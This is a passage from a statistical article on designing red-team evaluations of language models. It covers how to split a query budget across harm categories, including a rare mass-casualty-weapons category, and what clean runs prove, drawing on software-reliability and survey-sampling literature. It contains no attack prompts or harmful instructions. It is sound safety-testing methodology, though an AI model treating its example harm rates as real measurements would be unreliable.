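Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test. If Λ is 1, the result is no evidence either way, and if Λ is near zero, it is strong evidence of safety. With 520 clean queries and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unacceptable from 50 to about 44 percent.

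The red team's 2,995 clean queries do better, with a ratio of 0.22, but they still leave an 18 percent probability that the rate is 1 in 1,000. The probability stays this high, even though the same result excludes that rate at 95 percent confidence, because a model with half the rate would also be unlikely to produce a clean run. Its chance is 22 percent, compared with 5 percent for a model with the full rate. If the alternative were a model that never fails, p_s would be zero and the ratio would be (1 − p_u)^n, the same 5 percent as in the upper bound.

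Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a feasible budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of queries, the best possible result is a clean run of the largest feasible size, N. No way of rescoring or combining the results afterwards can raise the ceiling. Setting Λ equal to the threshold that a decision requires, τ, and solving for the unacceptable rate gives the boundary

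p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

where r is p_s divided by p_u. For unacceptable rates below p_min, no feasible benchmark provides the required evidence, even if every response is harmless. With 100,000 queries, r at one half and a threshold that only halves the odds, the boundary is 1.4 in 100,000. If the red team spent all 10,000 of its queries on D, its boundary would be 1.4 in 10,000. D's true rate is already below that.

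The threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is unacceptable are at most 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds O times Λ, the threshold is

τ = 1 / (L × O)

If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. With r again at one half, the test requires 915 clean queries for an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Running 9,204 queries would use almost all of the red team's budget. If other evidence had already reduced the odds to 1 in 10, the 1 in 1,000 rate would require 4,602 queries. A loss ratio of 100 seems low for mass-casualty weapons, and a higher ratio would require more queries.

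Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one failure. At an unacceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 and 520 queries, the failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as the clean run, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 1 in 100, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much as the failure. A model with a rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five failures in 520 queries, so a single failure, like a clean run, is evidence for the lower rate.

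### The audit of eight suites

The eight suites Kaur examined range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. A suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent when a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100, and seven of the eight have that many. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, none has enough. The chance of a clean run is then 73 percent on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59 percent on AdvBench (520 prompts), and 12 percent on the largest suite, a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench.

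Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one model. If a new model halved a harm rate of 1 in 100, a team would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting it ranges from 15 to 59 percent.

The audit is more informative about sample sizes than about the suites. The only figure specific to each suite is its number of prompts, and Kaur assumed the harm rates, guided by published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these differences and defends the comparison on the grounds that people cite all eight suites in support of releasing a model.

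The formulas assume a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent queries, so a run with no failures is less informative when the prompts are related. Kaur claims no new mathematics and says the boundary would move if someone found an adaptive testing method whose required number of queries grows more slowly than 1/p as harm becomes rarer. Kaur already argues that skilled attack campaigns can provide much more evidence per attempt than fixed prompts. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, and security companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The arithmetic is easy to check and doesn't depend on Kaur's affiliation.

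The weakest part of the argument is the limit of 100,000 queries, which is an assumption about what is affordable. With a million queries, the boundary would be ten times lower. "No feasible benchmark" therefore means a test would currently cost too much, and engineers have argued over a very similar claim for decades.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

In the early 1990s, some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical test could show software to be that reliable. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fail about once every ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing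 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly, because the tests can compress years of use. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system that handles one input a month would take 16 days. Flight software already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time. A red team can save time this way because weapons requests make up only one in 1,000 requests in the population, and the team can send them one after another. In the example, 3,000 queries in D cover as many weapons requests as about three million random queries.

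Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. For someone with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the system has only a 50:50 chance of lasting that long again. If we count queries instead of hours, after 2,995 clean queries in D there is an even chance that the next 2,995 will be clean. A service with 100 million requests from the example population would receive 100,000 weapons requests, and by the formula, its chance of handling all of them without a failure is about 3 percent.

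Repairing each failure as it appears does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The common faults had surfaced early, and the remaining ones were rare and slow to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. A red team that retrains a model after a failure in D has the same difficulty, because it ran its earlier clean queries on the model as it was before retraining.

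Faster computers have weakened part of the argument. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, notes that 4.61 million tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million at 99 percent confidence. An automated setup at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine would run all 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes. Ashmore adds that the tests must resemble real use, and that a program must be able to check every answer. The control algorithm in his example had a formal specification to check answers against, but a red team has no such specification for what counts as help with a weapon.

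Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but argue that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the answers. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had set no such limit and consider it absurd to apply one to every system. For a red team, the lowest rate that testing can support therefore depends on the price of a query and the reliability of the grader, both of which can change.

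Other evidence can also reduce the number of queries needed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99 percent confident, before any testing, that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. Under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95. After only 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 1 in 1,745. The rule of three, using those 50 demands alone, would give an upper bound of 6 percent on the failure rate, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the expert's initial judgment.

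Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend this approach to the chance of surviving many future demands. Suppose the red team starts out 90 percent confident that D's rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The chance that 2,995 queries all come back clean is then at least 67 percent. After 2,995 clean queries, their formula gives at least a 72 percent chance that the next 2,995 will also be clean. The test therefore uses 30 percent of the budget to raise the lower bound by five percentage points.

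In the analysis by Bishop and colleagues, the expert can never justify a rate below the original 1 in 2,000, however long the clean run, unless there is some chance that the system has no faults. If there is, that possibility becomes more likely with every clean demand and eventually dominates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly finds that when tests may depend on one another, clean results may add no confidence unless the system could be fault-free or other evidence excludes the pessimistic explanations. Bishop and colleagues think an engineer might reasonably believe that a very simple, formally verified design is fault-free. That belief is much harder to defend for a large language model, which has no complete specification to verify and accepts any text as input.

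## How can one budget serve both the average and the rare categories?

The compromise that loses the least precision is to reserve a fixed number of queries, called a floor, for the rare category and divide the rest by Neyman allocation. In the example, 2,995 of the 10,000 queries (30 percent) go to D, enough to put its harm rate below 1 in 1,000 if none of them produces a harmful response. The other 7,005 estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 0.160 percentage points, about 19 percent larger than the 0.134 under plain Neyman allocation.

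Statisticians have proposed other compromises, each with its own objective. The table applies them to the example, using the true harm rates. The severity rule counts one failure in D as 10,000 failures elsewhere.

| Rule | n_h in proportion to | Queries to D | Standard error of the overall rate (points) | Upper bound on D after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | W_h σ_h | 1 | 0.134 | 95% |
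| Equal absolute precision | σ_h² | 13 | 0.207 | 21% |
| Smallest sum of interval widths | (W_h σ_h)^(2/3) | 13 | 0.138 | 21% |
| Power allocation, q = ½ | (W_h p_h)^½ σ_h / p_h | 201 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | ¼ + W_h | 1,255 | 0.153 | 0.24% |
| Floor for D | W_h σ_h for the rest | 2,995 | 0.160 | 0.10% |
| Severity weights | W_h s_h σ_h | 4,282 | 0.177 | 0.07% |
| Equal relative precision | σ_h² / p_h² | 9,836 | 1.46 | 0.03% |

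Once the team has fixed the number of queries in D, Neyman allocation of the remainder gives the smallest possible standard error. The floor method divides the remainder this way, so it is a benchmark for the others. With 201 queries in D, its standard error is 0.135 points, compared with 0.145 for power allocation. With 1,255 queries in D, it is 0.143, compared with 0.153 for the half-and-half rule. A team that chooses power allocation or the half-and-half rule accepts a larger standard error in exchange for extra precision in B and C.

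### Floors and ceilings

D contributes almost nothing to the variance of the overall rate, so the price of a floor is easy to work out. If n_D queries go to D, the standard error is very nearly

(sum of W_h σ_h over the other strata) / √(n − n_D)

Reserving a fraction f of the budget therefore multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − f). The increase is about 5 percent when f is a tenth, 19 percent when it is three tenths and 41 percent when it is half.

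Floors suit a test with one or two catastrophic categories. If three categories each required 2,995 queries, only 1,015 would remain for everything else, and the standard error of the overall rate would be about 0.42 points, three times what it is under Neyman allocation.

A team may want floors for ordinary categories too. Suppose it wants the standard error in each of A, B and C to be at most 20 percent of that category's harm rate. The standard error of p̂_h is σ_h/√n_h, so the condition is

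n_h ≥ σ_h² / (0.2 p_h)² = (1 − p_h) / (0.04 p_h)

This gives floors of 1,225 for A, 2,475 for B and 475 for C. D keeps its floor of 2,995, because the 20 percent condition would require about 250,000 queries there.

The team starts with Neyman allocation, raises any stratum below its floor to that floor, and divides the remaining budget among the other strata. It repeats this until every stratum meets its floor.

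| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | 1,225 | 2,475 | 475 | 2,995 |
| Neyman allocation of all 10,000 | 7,337 | 1,862 | 800 | 1 |
| B and D raised to their floors | 4,085 | 2,475 | 445 | 2,995 |
| C raised to its floor | 4,055 | 2,475 | 475 | 2,995 |

Category C had enough queries at first, but fell below its floor after B and D received their queries. The final standard error is 0.169 points.

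A category has a ceiling when its supply of prompts is limited, as in the earlier case of a pool with 500 self-harm prompts. If there are no floors, the team cuts every stratum that exceeds its ceiling down to that ceiling, shares out the freed queries, and repeats. Combining floors and ceilings is harder, because raising one stratum to its floor can leave another below a ceiling it had reached earlier.

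Suppose A has only 5,200 prompts and D needs at least 2,995 queries. Neyman allocation would give A 7,337 queries, so the team cuts A to 5,200. That leaves 4,800 for B, C and D, but D's share is only one query, so the team raises D to 2,995. A, B and C then share the remaining 7,005, and A's Neyman share is 5,140. Because this is below A's limit, keeping A at 5,200 would use 60 queries that are worth more in B and C.

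Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2024), in *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints*, give a method for allocating a sample when strata have both floors and ceilings. It applies the ceilings first, then fixes any strata at or below their floors, and repeats both steps on the remaining strata, including those it had set to their ceilings. They prove that it finds the best allocation in at most one more round than there are strata, and show that a simpler extension of the ceiling procedure can give the wrong answer. Their example with ten strata takes six rounds and ends with seven strata at their floors, one at its ceiling and two in between. The R package stratallo implements the method.

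Each stratum gets k·W_h σ_h queries, raised to its floor or cut to its ceiling where necessary, with the constant k chosen so that the allocations add up to the budget. The only exception is when every stratum ends up at its floor or ceiling.

### Precision targets for every category and the total

A floor protects a single stratum. A team might also have targets for groups of strata, such as all cyber misuse in every language, or for several models tested on the same queries. Bethel's method, from 1989, takes all the targets at once and finds the cheapest sample that meets them:

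minimise the sum of c_h n_h, subject to Var(estimate for group d) ≤ V_d for every group d and for the total

Here c_h is the cost of a query and V_d is the largest variance the team will tolerate for group d.

Tam (2026), in *More with Less*, shows that separate Neyman allocations can meet a national target and still miss regional ones. Tam simulates a labour-force survey that measures employment, unemployment and hours worked in a population of a million, divided into 100 strata and ten regions. The targets are a standard error of at most 3 percent of the national figure and 8 percent of each regional one. A common practice is to calculate a Neyman allocation for each variable and use the largest number in each stratum. Here that gives a sample of 68,697 people, the same number that Neyman allocation gives for unemployment alone, which is the rarest of the three and needs the largest sample.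 This sample meets the national target, but the standard error for unemployment is 13.5 percent in the worst region. Bethel's method meets every target with 91,308 people, a third more.

Tam then reduces the sample to 18,262 by adding a statistical model that pulls each region's estimate towards the general pattern. This reduction depends on the model, and Tam notes that the model biases the estimates for regions that differ from the pattern. In red-teaming, a similar model would estimate the failure rate for weapons requests partly from the rates for insults and fraud, which few people would want.

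When each target covers one stratum, Bethel's constraints reduce to a minimum sample size for each stratum and a limit on the variance of the total. For this case, *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) minimises the total sample while limiting the sampling error of every stratum mean and of the population mean. It tests the method on Statistics Canada's monthly survey of retailers.

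A red team that starts from targets can also check whether its budget is large enough. If it wants a standard error of 0.15 points on the overall rate and a bound of 1 in 1,000 on D, it needs 7,928 queries for the first and 2,995 for the second, or 10,923 in total. With a budget of 10,000, it has to relax one of the targets. Keeping the full Neyman precision of 0.134 points along with the bound on D would take about 13,000 queries.

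### Equal precision in every category

MLCommons publishes a grade for every hazard, and a reader who compares such grades might expect them all to be equally reliable. Cohen and Naus (2007), in *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims*, work out what this implies for auditors who divide claims into strata by dollar amount. The auditor first chooses a margin of error g_h for each stratum. Since the margin is proportional to σ_h/√n_h, the sample sizes follow:

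n_h in proportion to σ_h² / g_h²

If every category must have the same absolute margin, n_h is proportional to the variance σ_h². Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reach the same rule by minimising the largest expected squared error in any category. In the example, C gets 6,161 queries because its 5 percent harm rate gives it the largest variance. The standard error is about 0.28 percentage points in every category, which is reasonable for A, B or C but is 28 times the true rate in D, which gets 13 queries.

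Carpentier and colleagues give the extreme case of a category with a variance of exactly zero, where a single sample is enough to learn the average. The red team can rely on this only if it knows the variance is zero, and it tests D because it doesn't know that.

If each stratum's margin of error must be the same percentage of its harm rate, n_h must be proportional to σ_h²/p_h², which is (1 − p_h)/p_h for yes-or-no scores. Strata with rarer failures therefore get more queries. D gets 9,836 of the 10,000 queries, A gets 48, B gets 97 and C gets 19. The standard error of the overall rate rises to 1.46 points, more than three quarters of that rate. Even with this allocation, the standard error in every stratum is about as large as the harm rate, and reducing it to 20 percent of the rate would take about 254,000 queries in total.

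The rule works well when the rates are closer together. If a team used it to divide 10,000 queries among A, B and C alone, it could estimate each rate with a standard error of 13 percent of the rate's value. A team could use the rule for the common categories and handle D separately.

Cohen and Naus also propose a rule between the two, with margins proportional to the square root of each stratum's average, so that n_h is proportional to σ_h²/p_h. For harm rates, this ratio is 1 − p_h, which is close to 1 when failures are uncommon. The allocation is therefore almost equal, with 2,551 queries in D and a standard error of 0.203 points. The best argument for dividing prompts equally among categories, as many benchmarks do, is that each category's margin then grows with the square root of its harm rate.

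Every allocation determines a margin of error for each category. Cohen and Naus show that Neyman allocation gives margins proportional to √(σ_h/W_h). For the red team, the margin in D is then seven times as wide as in A, although D's harm rate is 200 times lower.

### Power allocation and mixtures

National statistical offices face a milder version of the problem when they publish figures for both large and small provinces. In 1988, Bankier proposed a rule with an adjustable exponent, and *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* gives its formula:

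n_h in proportion to X_h^q × CV_h

X_h measures the size of stratum h, and the exponent q sets how much size counts. CV_h is the stratum's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which here is σ_h/p_h. The rule multiplies each stratum's relative error by X_h^q, then minimises the sum of the squares.

If X_h is the expected share of harmful responses, W_h p_h, then at q = 1 the formula reduces to W_h σ_h, which is Neyman allocation. At q = 0, size has no effect, and D gets 8,243 queries. At q = ½, the formula simplifies to √(W_h(1 − p_h)), which is nearly the square root of the target weight, and A, B, C and D get 5,265, 3,162, 1,372 and 201 queries.

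Power allocation suits a test with many categories of different sizes when the team will report every category and none is catastrophic. Setting q = ½ gives B and C about 70 percent more queries than Neyman allocation does, and raises the standard error of the overall rate by only 9 percent.

The rule is an inefficient way to protect D, and it is hard to control. Lowering q to ¼ gives D 2,409 queries, but it also moves so many from A to B and C that the standard error rises to 0.180 points. The floor method gives D 2,995 queries with a standard error of 0.160 points. The choice of size measure matters as much as the exponent. If X_h were the target weight W_h instead of W_h p_h, D would get 2,114 queries at q = ½ instead of 201. No value of q has a direct meaning for safety, whereas a floor of 2,995 queries corresponds to a bound that the team can state.

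The same article describes a simpler mixture, which Costa, Satorra and Ventura proposed in 2004. It adds k times the proportional allocation to 1 − k times the equal one. With k at one half, D gets 1,255 queries, the average of 10 and 2,500. The mixture requires no knowledge of the harm rates and guarantees every category at least (1 − k)n/H queries.

### Severity weights

The rules so far treat a failure in D as no worse than a failure in A, and protect D only because it is small. A team can instead put the difference into the quantity it estimates. The severity weight s_h is how bad one failure in stratum h is compared with one failure in a reference stratum, and the severity-weighted harm is

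sum of W_h s_h p_h

Its variance is the sum of W_h² s_h² σ_h²/n_h. This is the earlier variance with W_h s_h in place of W_h, so the best allocation is Neyman's with the same substitution:

n_h in proportion to W_h s_h σ_h

Survey statisticians have a similar idea. *Sample size calculation for small-area estimation* (2006) has the designer state an "inferential priority" for each area before dividing the sample, and illustrates the method with a survey of Switzerland's 26 cantons.

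Severity weights work well for a category that is serious but fails often enough to measure. If the team considers a self-harm failure five times as bad as an abusive reply, C's allocation rises from 800 queries to 3,029. The team should then see about 150 failures in C, which is plenty for a good estimate. The standard error of the plain overall rate rises only to 0.148 points.

Suppose the team sets D's weight at 10,000. D then gets 4,282 queries, and its true contribution to severity-weighted harm is 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.0001, or 0.001. The other three strata contribute 0.01895, so D accounts for 5 percent of the total.

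The allocation is optimal for this total, but the estimate it produces is misleading. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 65 percent chance that none of the 4,282 queries in D fails, which makes the estimated harm from weapons zero. If one fails, the estimated rate is 1 in 4,282, or 2.3 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but no single test can come close to the true rate.

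An upper bound describes the result better than an estimate of zero. After 4,282 clean queries, D's rate could still be as high as 0.07 percent, and its contribution to severity-weighted harm as high as 0.007. Weapons failures could therefore add as much as 37 percent to the harm from everything else.

The allocation also depends, through σ_D, on the harm rate the team assumes for D. If the team assumed 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, D would get 697 queries, and if it assumed 1 in 1,000, D would get 7,030. So the team tests weapons requests less when it is more confident that the model refuses them. A floor based on an upper bound doesn't have this problem.

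Severity weights are still useful for checking whether a floor is reasonable. The severity rule would produce the floor of 2,995 with a weight of about 5,700. If the team believes a weapons failure is far worse than 5,700 abusive replies, it has reason to set a higher floor.

### Minimising a sum of bounds

If the team is going to report upper bounds, it could choose the allocation that makes the bounds as tight as possible. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, derives the general rule for intervals whose widths shrink as a power of the sample size. Suppose that stratum h adds a_h/n_h^β to the total width, where a_h is a constant and β is the speed at which the interval narrows. The objective is

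minimise the sum of a_h / n_h^β, with the n_h adding up to n

As with Neyman allocation, the gain from an extra query, here βa_h/n_h^(β+1), must be the same in every stratum, which gives

n_h in proportion to a_h^(1/(1+β))

In a stratum with a fair number of failures, the width is a multiple of σ_h/√n_h. Then β is ½, a_h is proportional to W_h σ_h, and

n_h in proportion to (W_h σ_h)^(2/3)

The exponent of 2/3 makes the allocation more even than Neyman's because it minimises a sum of widths, whereas Neyman allocation minimises a sum of variances, in which large terms count for more. In the example, B rises from 1,862 queries to 2,458 and C from 800 to 1,399, while the standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.134 to 0.138 points. In Hait's simulation with four strata, the 2/3 rule raised the variance by only 1 percent and reduced the sum of widths by less than half a percent.

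D gets only 13 queries from the 2/3 rule, because the formula assumes a width of σ_D/√n_D. A stratum without failures behaves differently. Its upper bound is about 3/n_h, so β is 1. With severity weights included, a_h is 3W_h s_h, and

n_h in proportion to √(W_h s_h)

Hait warns that strata with almost no variation have intervals that shrink faster and need separate treatment, and this is the simplest such case. The harm rate is no longer in the formula, so an optimistic guess about D's rate can't reduce its allocation. With all severity weights at 1, D gets 199 queries, nearly the same as under power allocation with q = ½. If D's weight is 10,000, it gets 6,699.

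In the example, testing will probably find no failures in D but some in each of the other strata, so neither formula fits all four. The team can minimise the mixed sum numerically, using 3W_D s_D/n_D for D and 1.645W_h σ_h/√n_h for the rest. This gives D about 130 queries at a severity weight of 1 and about 6,320 at 10,000. At the higher weight, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.227 points. If the team finds this too high, it either thinks 10,000 overstates the severity of a failure in D or cares about the overall rate for reasons that the sum leaves out.

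### What a guarantee for every category costs

Adding up the bounds of separate strata also gives a bound on the overall rate, but a loose one, because the sum allows for the worst case in every stratum at once. In a pooled estimate, an overestimate in one stratum tends to cancel an underestimate in another.

Hait compares separate guarantees for H strata with a single pooled guarantee, assuming the strata have equal weight and variance. Each stratum gets n/H queries, so its interval is √H times as wide as a pooled interval based on all n. The weighted average of the separate intervals is just as wide, and the Bonferroni correction widens it further. Matching the pooled width therefore takes at least H times as many queries, or at least 12 times the budget for 12 hazard categories.

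The penalty is smaller when one stratum dominates. In the red team's example, the 2/3 rule gives a sum of widths 1.53 times the pooled width, compared with √4 = 2 times for four equal strata. Correcting for four simultaneous bounds raises the first ratio from 1.53 to about 2.1.

Hait also measured how many questions were needed on real evaluation data, using the answers of 15 language models to questions from MMLU, an academic benchmark with 57 subjects. The task was to establish that the best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was more accurate than the runner-up, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The procedure drew questions one at a time and stopped when its interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero. It used confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

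The best allocation rules needed a median of about 24,000 to 30,000 questions to give each of the 57 subjects a separate guarantee, depending on how the subjects were weighted. A single pooled guarantee needed a median of 305. Changing the allocation rule while keeping the 57 guarantees saved between 6 and 27 percent of the questions, far less than switching to the pooled guarantee.

Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself because, as Hait acknowledges, adding up 57 separate intervals is a deliberately conservative way to answer a question about the total. Sharper methods can keep the strata without the full penalty. The pooled result also does not describe any single subject. It is still sound advice to decide which guarantees are necessary before choosing an allocation, and to keep separate ones for the categories that will be reported or acted on individually. The red team needs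 one guarantee for the overall rate and one for D. It can report A, B and C as estimates with standard errors, without a joint guarantee.

### Designing for a release decision

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which side of a limit the model is on. It may not need the most accurate estimate, because a rough measurement can be enough when the model is far from the limit.

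Suppose the company will release the model if the red team can show, at 95 percent confidence, that the overall harm rate is below 2.5 percent and that D's rate is below 1 in 1,000. The true overall rate is 1.895 percent, which is 0.605 percentage points under the limit. To have a 95 percent chance of showing that the overall rate is under the limit, the red team needs a standard error of at most 0.605/3.29, or 0.184 points. (The divisor is the sum of 1.645 for the confidence level and 1.645 for the chance of success.) About 5,260 queries divided among A, B and C are enough.

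The remaining 4,740 queries can go to D, enough for a plan that allows one failure. With only the floor of 2,995 queries in D, this model would have a 98 percent chance of passing the overall test, a 74 percent chance of passing the test in D, and a 73 percent chance of passing both. With 4,740, the chances are 95 percent for the overall test, 92 percent for D, and 87 percent for both. The overall estimate is less accurate, but the company is more likely to reach the right decision.

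Neither test needs a correction for multiple bounds. The company releases the model only if it passes both, so a model that breaks one of the limits can be released only if it passes the test for that limit by luck, and the chance of this is at most 5 percent. Hait applies this classical result to three different weightings of the MMLU subjects. Showing that the better model was ahead under all three took a median of 285 questions, while reporting a separate interval for each weighting took 445.

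The design changes again if the team looks at results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is conclusive. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) study a developer who must decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. The outcome for each prompt is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. A language model judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and human experts label a few prompts to correct its predictions.

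Their test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the update is no better than a set tolerance. Each bet must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative, whatever the next label is. If the hypothesis is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, so the tester can stop and reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

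This restriction makes Neyman allocation a poor choice. To keep the estimate correct on average, the method divides each difference between label and prediction by the rate at which it labels that kind of prompt. A large difference on a rarely labelled prompt therefore shifts the estimate enormously, so the tester has to keep every bet small in case one occurs.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two prompts. On the first, the judge is 99 percent sure that only the new version is correct, so the standard deviation is 0.157, but the outcome could fall 1.985 below the prediction. On the second, the judge has no idea which version is better, so the standard deviation is 0.894, but the outcome can fall only 1 below the prediction. Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds, the worst outcome on the first would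 move a single-label estimate down by 6.6, compared with 0.6 for the second. Labelling in proportion to the possible shortfall would limit both shifts to about 1.5.

The best design provably labels every prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. Above that minimum, it distributes labels so that one more would speed up the test equally wherever it was added. Neyman allocation needed 6.49 times as many labels as this design on average in the simulations, 2.75 times as many on EVOUNA, a collection of human-graded answers from question-answering systems, and 9.47 times as many on MMLU-Pro. Uniform sampling with the same judge needed only 1.16 times as many in the simulations and 1.36 times as many on MMLU-Pro. Neyman allocation did worse with a better judge. In the hardest simulated case, the number of labels it needed grew from 1,426 to 2,743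 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent, because it labelled the confident predictions less and less often.

These experiments measured accuracy, not harm, but a weapons query resembles the first prompt. The team expects a refusal, so the predicted variance is tiny, and a failure would be a very large surprise. The same reasoning, applied to severity-weighted harm, gives each stratum a floor proportional to W_h s_h(1 − p_h), the weighted size of the worst surprise. If all failures are equally severe, these floors are close to proportional allocation. With a severity weight of 10,000, D's floor is about 15 times A's, no matter how small the team believes D's harm rate is.

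## What if the failure rates are not known in advance?

A red team that doesn't know the failure rates can run a small pilot batch of queries and use the results to allocate the rest. This works for categories in which the model fails often enough for the pilot to catch some failures. When failures are as rare as they are in category D, the pilot almost always finds none, and the allocation then depends on what the team assumed about D beforehand. Setting a minimum number of queries for D before the pilot is safer than using any rule that adapts to the results.

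### Allocating from a pilot

The standard procedure has two stages. The team first sends the same number of queries to every stratum, calculates the harm rate p̂_h in each, and estimates the standard deviation as √(p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)). It then puts these estimates into the Neyman formula and sends each stratum the additional queries needed to reach its allocation. This is a plug-in rule, because it treats the estimates as if they were the true values.

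Suppose the pilot has 200 queries in each stratum, or 800 in total.

| Stratum | Expected failures in the pilot | Chance of a clean pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A: everyday abusive content | 4 | 1.8% |
| B: fraud and cyber misuse | 2 | 13% |
| C: self-harm | 10 | below 0.01% |
| D: mass-casualty weapons | 0.02 | 98% |

If the pilot finds no failures in a stratum, its estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula allocates no more queries to that stratum. For D, this does not hurt the estimate of the overall rate, because Neyman allocation would give D only one query even if the team knew its true harm rate. But without more queries, the upper bound on D's harm rate stays at 1.5 percent.

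The rule also fails when the team uses severity weights to protect D. With a weight of 10,000, the best number of queries for D is 4,282, but no pilot result leads to a number close to that. In 98 percent of pilots, the team finds no failures in D, and D gets nothing beyond its first 200 queries. In nearly all the others, the team finds one failure. D's estimated harm rate is then 0.5 percent, 50 times the true rate, and D gets about 8,400 queries.

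Clean pilots in A and B do distort the estimate of the overall rate. If B's pilot is clean, the team stops testing B with an estimated harm rate of zero, so the overall estimate is about 0.25 percentage points too low, or nearly two standard errors. A clean pilot in A is less likely, but it removes 1.4 of the 1.895 percentage points from the estimate. These two outcomes alone add 2.4 times the variance of Neyman allocation to the mean squared error. Proportional allocation needs no pilot, and its variance is only about 4 percent above the minimum.

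Economists meet the same problem when they divide people between a treatment group and a control group. In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) notes that if all the pilot results in one group are identical, the plug-in rule assigns nobody to that group in the main experiment. In simulations based on four field experiments, a pilot of 30 people made the rule's average loss infinite in six of nine settings. In a stratified setting, the variance under the rule was up to 72 percent above the minimum, compared with at most 5.6 percent for an allocation that ignored the pilot. Of 991 registered trials that reported a pilot, only 24 reported using it to set the group sizes.

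The plug-in rule can also do worse than an even split when no estimate is zero. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that this happens when the two groups have similar standard deviations, because departing from an even split then gains little and noise in the estimates moves the allocation away from the best one. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the rule does worse whenever the ratio of the standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range is 0.81 to 1.23.

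How quickly this range narrows depends on the kurtosis of the outcomes, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For yes-or-no scores with rare failures, kurtosis is roughly one divided by the harm rate, or about 98 in B and about 10,000 in D. The pilot's estimate of a stratum's variance is therefore only as good as its count of failures there, and a count that averages two is very noisy.

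### What to assume after a clean pilot

The simplest remedy is to smooth the estimate by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary harmless response to each stratum's results. A clean pilot of 200 then gives a rate of 1/202, or 0.5 percent, instead of zero. This works well in B, which would get about 1,390 queries after a clean pilot, compared with the ideal 1,862. If the estimates for A and C were accurate, the variance of the overall rate would then be only about 2 percent above the minimum.

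It works less well in D. The table shows how many of the 10,000 queries D would get after a clean pilot of 200 queries, under several assumptions about D's harm rate. The calculations use the true standard deviations for the other strata.

| Assumption about D | Assumed harm rate | Queries to D, all failures equal | Queries to D, severity weight 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pilot estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
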